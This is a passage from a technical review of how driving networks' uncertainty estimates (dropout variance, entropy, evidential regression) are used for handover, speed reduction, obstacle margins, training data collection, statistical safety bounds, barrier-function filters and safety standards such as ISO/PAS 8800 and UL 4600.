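The rule also assumes that the variances of different networks are comparable. Lee and colleagues attribute the GPS network's low variance to its simpler structure and inputs, and to GPS data changing less than images do between training and testing. A simpler network isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose the GPS network normally has a variance of 0.0005 and a camera network has 0.002. A fault that triples the GPS network's variance raises it to 0.0015, still below the camera network's, so the car continues to follow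 the faulty network.

If both variances are calibrated, following the GPS network is the right choice, because its error is still likely to be smaller. If they aren't, the car may follow the less accurate network. Lee and colleagues used Concrete dropout to improve calibration, but they didn't compare the three variances with steering errors. An engineer could use held-out laps to find a correction factor for each variance. Dividing each variance by its normal value would be simpler and would reveal a fault sooner, but it would ignore that some networks steer better than others.

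Comparing variances is easier to defend when they all come from one network. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) compare predictions for several versions of one camera image. They trained a driving network in the CARLA simulator in three kinds of weather and tested it in heavy rain. A second network redraws each rainy image in several styles taken from the training weather. The driving network, trained with the heteroscedastic loss, predicts an acceleration, a steering angle and a braking command for each version, with a variance for each. The car then uses the prediction with the lowest variance.

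Tai and colleagues report that this strategy outperformed earlier methods in CARLA, especially among moving traffic and pedestrians. It needs no dropout passes but must process several images. The main danger is that redrawing could remove something important, such as a pedestrian, and the resulting image may have the lowest variance because it looks like an easy, empty road.

### Sharing the steering with a person

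Handover and switching are all-or-nothing, so the steering command can jump when control changes. Amini and colleagues instead propose to blend the human's command $u_H$ with the network's command $u_N$:

$$u = (1-w)\,u_N + w\,u_H, \qquad w = \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

The engineer chooses $\kappa$, which converts the variance into the human's share of the steering. Its value depends on the dropout rate.

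Suppose the network steers 0.10, the human steers 0.30 and $\kappa$ is 100. At a variance of 0.002, the human's share is 0.2 and the car steers 0.14. At 0.008, the share is 0.8 and the car steers 0.26. At 0.015, the share is 1.5 and the car steers 0.40, which is more than either the network's or the human's value. The published rule sets no upper limit on the share, so an engineer would have to cap it at 1.

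Inverse-variance weighting keeps the share between 0 and 1 without a cap. If the human's command has variance $V_H$ and the network's has variance $V_N$, the human's share is

$$w = \frac{V_N}{V_N+V_H}.$$

When the network's variance is small, this is close to $V_N/V_H$, so $\kappa = 100$ corresponds to a human variance of 0.01. The three shares in the example would then be 0.17, 0.44 and 0.60. The human's influence grows more slowly, and a very uncertain network keeps some control unless its variance is far above the human's.

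Like any averaging, blending fails when the human and the network choose different sides of an obstacle. Blending works best for small corrections within one lane, where the average of two reasonable commands is usually reasonable. It also requires a person to steer at all times, so it can make driving safer but can't let the driver rest. Amini and colleagues don't report any drives with the blended controller.

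### Slowing down

A vehicle can slow down without a second controller. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 60% of its original speed needs 36% of the original distance to stop. The car also receives more images per metre, and a given error in heading carries it sideways more slowly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tests this response on a real racing car that follows a track marked by traffic cones. A classifier predicts from the camera image whether the road ahead is straight or turns left or right, with three degrees of sharpness for each direction. A separate planner sets a target speed, and the car reduces it according to the entropy of the seven class probabilities.

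The classifier is a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium left or hard left", as well as to single classes. It uses neither dropout nor the heteroscedastic loss. It picked the right class for 75.5% of 184 test images, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

The paper gives entropies in nats at one point, but its thresholds make sense only in bits, because the maximum entropy for seven classes is 1.95 nats, or 2.81 bits. The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the number of equally likely classes that would produce each entropy.

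| Entropy | Share of the requested speed | Equally likely classes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Fewer than 4.6 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| 2.6 or more | 0 (throttle off) | 6.1 to 7 |

These thresholds are high. If the classifier gave hard left and hard right a 50% probability each, the entropy would be 1 bit and the car would keep its full speed. In practice, the classifier tended to spread its probability more widely when it was wrong. When it mistook a hard right turn for an easy left one, the average entropy was 2.31, which would reduce the speed to 80%, still a mild response to a mistake about which way the road turns.

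On a regular track, the car stayed close to its full requested speed for about 35 seconds, then slowed briefly in the more complex turns and almost stopped a few times. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much longer and often nearly stopped. Manchingal and colleagues report only the speeds, without lap times or a count of the cones hit, so the experiment shows that the car slowed more on the confusing track, but not that it drove more safely.

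The near-stops on the regular track would be a concern on the road, where a sudden loss of power can surprise the driver behind. A needless reduction to 90% would do little harm. The thresholds for full speed and no throttle are only 0.4 bits apart, so fairly small changes in entropy can cause large changes in speed. A continuous curve, or a limit on how quickly the speed can change, would make the response smoother.

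### Keeping further from obstacles

A car with a separate planner can keep more distance from obstacles when uncertainty is high. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) uses evidential regression to estimate an obstacle's position from camera and laser-scanner data. A model predictive controller then plans a path around the obstacle and leaves more room when the estimate is less certain. This uncertainty is in perception rather than in a control output, but an engineer could apply the same principle to a path with a predicted steering variance.

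Ham and Ahn use a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for the worst of several plausible probability distributions. They search a region containing 90% of the evidential distribution over the position's mean and variance for the least favourable values. They then require the car to be safe on average over the worst 10% of positions under those values.

The calculation has a simple result. For each direction $i$ on the ground, the planner replaces the obstacle's radius $r$ with

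$$b_i = \frac{\mu_{i,\max}-\mu_{i,\min}}{2} + 1.755\,\sigma_{i,\max} + r ,$$

where the $\mu$ values are the ends of the range of plausible means and $\sigma_{i,\max}$ is the largest plausible standard deviation. The factor 1.755 is the average of the worst 10% of a standard Gaussian. The planner then avoids a circle of radius $\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}$.

An obstacle might have a radius of 2.4 metres. If the plausible means span 0.4 metres and the largest standard deviation is 0.2 metres in both directions, each $b_i$ is 2.95 metres and the circle has a radius of 4.2 metres. With a span of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, the radius grows to 6.8 metres. With no uncertainty, it would still be 3.4 metres, 41% larger than the obstacle's, because the formula adds the full radius in both directions. This simplification makes the problem easier to solve but could rule out a narrow gap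 that is wide enough to drive through.

Ham and Ahn tested the planner in CARLA with 100 runs for each method and condition. In the familiar condition, the obstacle was a car, like the objects in the training data. In the unfamiliar condition, the obstacle was a motorcycle and the laser scanner was at a different height. The table compares their method with a planner that relies on a single estimate, one that uses the average of the worst 10% without allowing for model error, and one that allows for a fixed amount of model error.

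| Planner | Familiar, success / collision | Unfamiliar, success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Worst 10% | 93% / 0% | 72% / 28% |
| Fixed allowance for model error | 29% / 0% | 65% / 2% |
| Evidential allowance | 100% / 0% | 95% / 2% |

The planner with the fixed allowance was too cautious to reach its destination in most familiar runs. With the evidential allowance, the planner's closest distance to the obstacle's estimated centre rose from 5.0 in familiar conditions to 8.0 in unfamiliar ones, presumably in metres. The planner still collided twice in unfamiliar conditions and failed to reach its destination in another three runs.

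This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a response to uncertainty prevented collisions, but the task was narrow because the obstacles stood still and the car estimated their positions only once, at the start. The allowance also depends on how evidential regression divides the total variance, which its likelihood can't determine. The division worked well enough when the obstacle was a motorcycle, but it might not work for other obstacles, such as a fallen tree.

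### Asking the expert during training

High variance can also show where the network needs more training data. DAgger, a training method in which the network drives while an expert supplies the correct commands, normally switches control between the two at random. This is awkward for a human expert, who has to keep steering even when it has no effect. Random switching can also let a poor network drive the car into danger.

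Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer introduced DropoutDAgger in 2017 to make this process safer. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method returns control to the expert based on the variance of the dropout outputs. The engineer chooses both the dropout rate and the threshold by hand. The tasks didn't involve camera images.

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, applied a similar idea to driving with human experts. Their method, UAIL, runs 20 dropout passes per image and sorts the outputs into bins. It then computes

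$$U = \bigl(\mathrm{TD}\cdot H\cdot \mathrm{VR}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SD}\bigr)^2 .$$

TD measures how much the distribution of outputs has changed since the previous image, $H$ is the entropy of that distribution, VR is the variation ratio, and SD is the average distance from the most common output. The constant $\lambda$ brings the two terms to a similar size. If the passes disagree in the same way from one image to the next, TD is zero and only the SD term remains.

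The human takes over when the sum of $U$ over a short window exceeds a threshold. Suppose the window has five images and the threshold is 3. If one image scores 1.0 and the other four score 0.4, the sum is 2.6 and the network keeps driving. If three score 1.0 and two score 0.4, the sum is 3.8 and the human takes over. The human's steering becomes the label for every image, even those recorded while the network was driving.

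The score rose only slightly in new surroundings. Its median was 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in a new one, a rise of 4%. Unfamiliar weather raised it by 3%. But it was 30% higher for right turns than for driving straight through intersections, even in the training town with familiar weather and no traffic. Cui and colleagues conclude that different manoeuvres need different thresholds. With a single threshold, the human would take over mostly in turns, whether or not the place was new.

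Cui and colleagues compared UAIL with two other ways of collecting data. One switched control at random, with the network driving 40% of the time, and the other added noise to the human's steering to produce examples of recovery. Twelve people drove in CARLA with a steering wheel, for a total of two hours with each method. Cui and colleagues added the new data to a small starter set and tested the resulting networks at intersections. The final data sets were all the same size, except for the starter set alone and the full set of recordings.

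| Training data | Infraction rate in new data | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter set alone | None collected | 41% | 24% |
| Starter set and random old recordings | None collected | 52% | 34% |
| Starter set and most uncertain old recordings | None collected | 68% | 51% |
| All old recordings | None collected | 55% | 40% |
| Random switching | 20.1% | 58% | 44% |
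| Steering noise | 19.5% | 73% | 51% |
| UAIL | 13.8% | 74% | 61% |

UAIL was safer during data collection and did best in the new town. In the training town, it was only one percentage point better than adding noise. The results have no error bars, so the one-point difference is not evidence that UAIL is better, and the ten-point difference in the new town could partly be luck.

Training on the most uncertain old recordings gave nearly the same success rate as training on two hours of new driving with steering noise, and better results than training on all the old recordings. Cui and colleagues suggest that the full set mixed different driving styles, so more data could produce a worse driver. Selecting recordings by dropout uncertainty is therefore an easy experiment for anyone who already has a large collection, since it requires no new driving. A false alarm does little harm because it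 only adds an ordinary recording to the training set.

The drivers didn't find UAIL significantly harder than the other two methods, but their opinions of it were divided. Letting the car determine when to request help may suit some people better than others.

Kahn and colleagues used dropout in 2017 to make a robot more careful while it learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning. According to Tai and colleagues, the robot gradually updates its confidence about an obstacle and behaves more cautiously in unfamiliar situations early in training. Caution makes sense then because almost everything is unfamiliar and the network's predictions are least accurate. Lütjens and colleagues later applied the approach to places with many pedestrians.

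### Making other cars uncertain

A training program can also create difficult situations on purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* describes a simulation in which one network controls up to 32 cars at once. Half the cars try to drive well. The other half also earn a reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\bigl(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\bigr),$$

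where $U_j(t)$ is the dropout uncertainty of neighbour $j$ at time $t$. It combines disagreement about the best action with disagreement about how well the drive is likely to go.

The reward uses the change in uncertainty because a reward for its level would encourage cars to follow neighbours whose uncertainty was already high. If a neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and falls back to 0.1, the rewards add up to zero before discounting. A car can still gain by raising a neighbour's uncertainty and moving away before it falls, since the reward includes only the nearest three neighbours.

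For the first half of training, all the cars learn only to drive. The program then introduces the new reward gradually. At run time, every car drives normally with dropout off.

The table gives the share of cars that reached their goal without a collision in recorded scenes from three collections. The network trained only on scenes from Waymo.

| Test scenes | Ordinary self-play | Uncertainty reward |
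|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% |

The improvement was largest on unfamiliar datasets, where broader training should help most. Adding dropout to ordinary self-play lowered the Waymo score to 98.50%, so dropout itself didn't cause the improvement. The new reward more than made up for that drop.

On Waymo, however, the collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%, and the share of cars that left the road rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. If 2.25% of cars collided, at most 97.75% could have reached their goal without a collision. The scores don't fit this limit, so the paper must count the two figures differently, which makes the small Waymo gain hard to interpret. The results on the other two collections are more convincing because fewer cars left the road and the collision rate hardly changed.

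### A working fallback, enough time and steady control

On the road, a fallback has to work in the conditions where the network fails. The expert in Lee and colleagues' handover system has full information about the vehicle's state, so it can keep driving when the camera image is confusing. An expert that depends on satellite positioning would be no help in a tunnel, and a second camera network trained on the same recordings may be no better on a dirt track than the first. The lowest-variance rule can also fail, because it picks a network even when all of them are very uncertain. A sensible addition would be a variance limit above which the car slows to a stop.

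The fallback also needs enough time to take over. Lee and colleagues' expert sends 40 to 60 commands a second, so if it is already running, it can take over within a few hundredths of a second. A person who has to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel needs much longer. Keeping the expert running saves time but uses the power and computation the network was supposed to save.

Rapid switching is itself dangerous, because a car that stays in its lane under either of two controllers may leave it when alternating between them. Lee and colleagues left safe switching between their three networks to future work. The 2018 handover procedure avoids the problem by keeping the expert in control until the end of the run, but a car on a long journey eventually has to return control to the network.

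Sampling error makes switching more frequent. Suppose the true dropout variance equals the threshold and the car processes 20 frames a second, with 10 dropout passes per frame. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, about 44% of the variance estimates would exceed the threshold, and control would switch about ten times a second.

A common remedy is to make it harder for the network to regain control than to lose it. For example, it might regain control only after 20 successive frames below the threshold. This stops the rapid switching, but each false alarm keeps the fallback in control for longer. With a threshold of 1.5 times the normal variance and 10 passes, a false alarm would come after about 7 frames of ordinary driving, and the network would take about 140 frames, or 7 seconds, to regain control. On an ordinary road, the fallback would therefore drive about 95% of the time. With 128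 passes, false alarms would be rare and the network would regain control in about one second, so it could do nearly all the driving.

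## Can these variances support a safety guarantee?

Engineers mostly use trial and error to set the thresholds for slowing down or handing over control, so a threshold that worked in tests has no stated limit on how often the car will still crash. Michelmore and colleagues (2019) provide such limits for steering networks with random weights, including dropout networks. The limits account exactly for sampling error, but not for errors in the sampled networks or the simulator.

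### Two probabilities

Michelmore and colleagues estimate one probability before the car drives and another while it drives. The first, probabilistic safety, is the probability that a simulated drive $\omega$ stays within a set of safe positions $X$ at every step up to a horizon $T$:

$$\eta_1 = P\bigl(\omega(k)\in X \text{ for all } k \in [0,T]\bigr).$$

A single unsafe step makes the whole drive unsafe. An engineer estimates $\eta_1$ by running many simulated drives and counting the safe ones.

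The second is decision confidence, the measure of agreement mentioned earlier in connection with the obstacle. For an image $o$, a chosen command $\pi(o)$, randomly drawn weights $w$ and a permitted distance $\epsilon$, it is

$$\eta_2 = P\bigl(|f^{w}(o)-\pi(o)|\le\epsilon\bigr).$$

If the car steers 0.11, $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and eight of ten dropout passes return between 0.06 and 0.16, the estimate is 0.8. The car can compute this for every frame.

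### How many samples the bound requires

Both estimates are proportions, since each drive is either safe or unsafe and each sampled command is either close enough or not. Let $\theta$ be the largest acceptable error in the estimate and $\gamma$ the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, gives a sufficient number of samples:

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

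The table uses $\gamma = 0.05$.

| Samples | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 128 | 0.12 |
| 738 | 0.05 |
| 18,445 | 0.01 |

With ten passes, an estimate of 0.8 guarantees only that the true confidence is above about 0.37. Lee and colleagues' small car ran 600 passes a second, so 738 full passes would take 1.2 seconds. The networks in the 2019 paper need much less computation per sample, because only their last layers are random.

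The bound covers one estimate at a time. An hour of driving at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 estimates, and keeping all of them within 0.05 with 95% probability would take 2,975 samples per frame. This is only four times as many as for a single estimate, because $\gamma$ appears inside a logarithm.

A smaller margin of error requires far more simulated drives. Measuring the share of unsafe drives to within one in 10,000 would take about 184 million. If no drive failed, about 30,000 would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, using an exact binomial calculation. Michelmore and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may need fewer samples, but their bound fixes the number in advance.

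### Braking before an obstacle

They tested both probabilities in the CARLA simulator with a PilotNet variant that chooses among steering classes. They compared three ways of sampling the last layers: Concrete dropout, variational inference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference here fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is slower, but it approaches the exact posterior as the number of samples grows.

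In one test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. The warning system had three levels.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the estimated probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In the training conditions, the estimate stayed at 1.00 and there were no requests for the operator to take over. These results are for variational inference, and the paper gives no corresponding figure for dropout.

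Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining how the uncertainty rose in simulated approaches to the obstacle. The 0.90 result therefore shows that braking can work when the engineer already knows how the uncertainty rises near the obstacle. Even an estimate of 1.00, with an error margin of 0.05, is compatible with one unsafe drive in 20.

The three levels need many samples to work properly. Suppose the true confidence is 0.8, so no confidence warning is due. With ten passes, the estimate would fall below 0.6 in 3.3% of frames. At 20 frames a second, with fresh masks each time, the car would brake unnecessarily about every 1.5 seconds. With 738 passes, this would practically never happen.

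### Rain on the roundabout

In the other test, the car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit. The training data came from CARLA's autopilot driving in clear weather at noon, and the test drives also included other weather and times of day.

| Method | Probability of a safe drive |
|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 |
| Dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
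| Dropout, with rain | 0.58 |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but it failed badly in the rain. The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 is what we would expect if a third of the drives were rainy and dropout failed all of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored lower than variational inference, although it should approximate the exact posterior more closely, so a closer approximation doesn't ensure safer driving.

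Both dropout scores can be correct within their margins because they apply to different sets of drives. An engineer who had never simulated rain would have had a valid statistical guarantee around 0.87 without knowing that the car couldn't drive in the rain.

The bound limits only the error from drawing a finite number of samples. It holds for a given approximate posterior, simulator and mix of test conditions, so it doesn't limit how far dropout's distribution is from the true posterior, a gap critics consider a serious problem, or how much CARLA differs from a real road. If every dropout pass gives the same wrong angle, 738 passes will give a precise estimate of a confidence near 1.

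The simulated score is still useful for finding gaps in the training data. Michelmore and colleagues suggest retraining the dropout network in all kinds of weather and expect it to score perfectly after that.

### A theorem with a condition

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) prove a stronger result by making the condition explicit. Their car follows another vehicle and keeps its lane using learned estimates of its heading, its position in the lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A Bayesian network uses these estimates to sample a set of states the car might really be in, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true.

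Under the theorem, the car stays safe if the sampled set always contains the true state. The theorem also requires a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, and a measure of risk under which any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The car with uncorrected perception was unsafe in 45 of 54 CARLA scenarios. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set failed to contain the true state at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the theorem's condition failed for about one observation in eleven.

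Stating a guarantee this way is useful because it gives engineers a condition to test. The condition concerns coverage, so a steering variance could be tested against it too. But coverage of 91%, or even 99%, is not enough for a theorem that requires 100%.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function provides a guarantee without using the network's variance. It is a function $h(x)$ of the vehicle's state $x$ that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. For a command $u$ to be acceptable, $h$ must not fall too quickly:

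$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. At the boundary, $h$ therefore can't fall at all. A safety filter checks the network's command and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that meets the condition.

Suppose $h$ is the distance to the edge of the lane in metres and $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. The car may then approach the edge at up to 50 centimetres a second when it is one metre away, but at no more than 10 centimetres a second when it is 20 centimetres away. The car in the earlier example, which drifted sideways at 23 centimetres a second while the dropout passes agreed, would trigger a correction about 46 centimetres from the edge. This example is simplified. Steering changes the car's heading before it changes the drift, so a practical $h$ has to include the heading.

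In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) distinguish this kind of safety from staying close to an expert's commands. Several methods that hand over control when uncertainty is high are designed to stay close to the expert, but even a small deviation from a safe command can take the vehicle out of the safe region.

The filter needs to know the car's state and how it will respond to a command. An end-to-end network has only the camera image, so Cosner and colleagues put the filter in the expert that supplies the training data. They prove that a network trained on this expert keeps the car in a slightly enlarged region,

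$$h(x)\ge\alpha^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{(Lr+M)^2}{2\varphi}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the network's largest error on the training samples, $r$ depends on how far apart the samples are near the boundary, and $L$ limits how quickly the network's command can change as the car moves. A larger $\varphi$ means a more cautious expert. The car can stray further outside the original region if the network fits badly, the samples are sparse or the commands change abruptly.

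In simulation, a camera-based network kept a car on its track for three seconds from every starting position tested. But $L$ and similar constants are hard to estimate, and Cosner and colleagues admit that their settings were probably much smaller than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the image depends only on the car's state, so the guarantee no longer applies if rain or new banners change the view from the same position.

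### A threshold that changes during the drive

Some safety filters learn their safety function from data, so the function is least reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the filter's threshold according to the filter's recent errors.

1. Before each step, a network predicts a safety value for the proposed command.
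2. After the step, the new image gives an updated value. If the prediction was too high, the filter records the difference.
3. The filter takes a high quantile of these past differences and adds it to the threshold.
4. If the next command's safety value is below the new threshold, a learned backup controller takes over.

The quantile changes through a level $\alpha_t$, which is unrelated to the barrier function's $\alpha$:

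$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

The target miss rate is $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the quantile (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which usually makes the filter stricter. Any other step raises the level by 0.01. If the level starts at 0.2, the miss rate over 1,000 steps must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. Unlike the guarantee from ordinary conformal prediction, this bound doesn't require exchangeable data.

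Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. It limits the average miss rate, so all the misses could come just before a crash. It also relies on the learned function to measure safety and doesn't certify the backup controller.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is negative.

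| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold, target 20% | 36 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive threshold, target 10% | 20 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter was much safer than the fixed one by this measure, but both prevented the car from reaching most of its goals.

The same update could in principle adjust the width of a steering interval, but it requires checking after each step whether the interval contained the correct value. The next image provides this check for the filter. When a steering network drives alone, there is no expert action to compare against, so the method would need an expert running in the background or a different quantity to predict, such as the car's position in the lane a second later.

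### What the standards ask for

Three standards cover different parts of the problem. The first, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a steering network misjudges a wet road. It also gives guidance for the operation phase (ISO, 2022), including what to observe in the field and how to resolve problems found there.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. It has sections on managing uncertainty, designing thresholds and taking technical safety measures during operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes run-time monitoring of AI behaviour and performance in its safety lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a variance that triggers braking could itself need a safety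 argument.

ISO says that AI uses vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so its document gives principles for building an argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Without such a target, an engineer can't show that a variance threshold is strict enough.

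The third standard is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision or any expectation that a person will intervene in normal driving. A warning for the operator to take over therefore can't be the main protection, although automatic braking could be. UL describes the standard as technology-neutral, so it doesn't require a variance or any other particular kind of monitor.

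### A variance in a safety case

UL 4600 relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A variance alone would be weak evidence. Farhad et al. (2023) argue that a model's own confidence can't establish its trustworthiness, because it comes from the same training data as the model's predictions and is prone to the same noise and biases.

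Test results for a monitor that uses the variance would be better evidence than the variance alone. Suppose an engineer claims that the monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous steering errors in time. If the errors in the test are independent and representative, catching 29 out of 29 would support the claim with 95% confidence. Supporting a 99% catch rate with the same confidence would require catching 299 out of 299. The engineer would also have to show that the fallback works and that false alarms don't create new hazards.

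*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) provides templates for arguments about safety monitors and for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument. An obvious defeater for a dropout monitor is that it uses the same network as the controller, so a road that causes a control error may also make the uncertainty estimate wrong. An independent check on the car's position in the lane would partly address this doubt.

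The variance could also help test the safety case once the car is on the road. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) describes safety performance indicators, which track whether the assumptions in a safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. If the safety case assumes that 1% of frames exceed the variance threshold and a new route produces 4%, engineers have a reason to investigate, even if the variance isn't calibrated. A rate that stays at 1% is much weaker evidence of safety, because dropout variance can stay low on an unfamiliar road.
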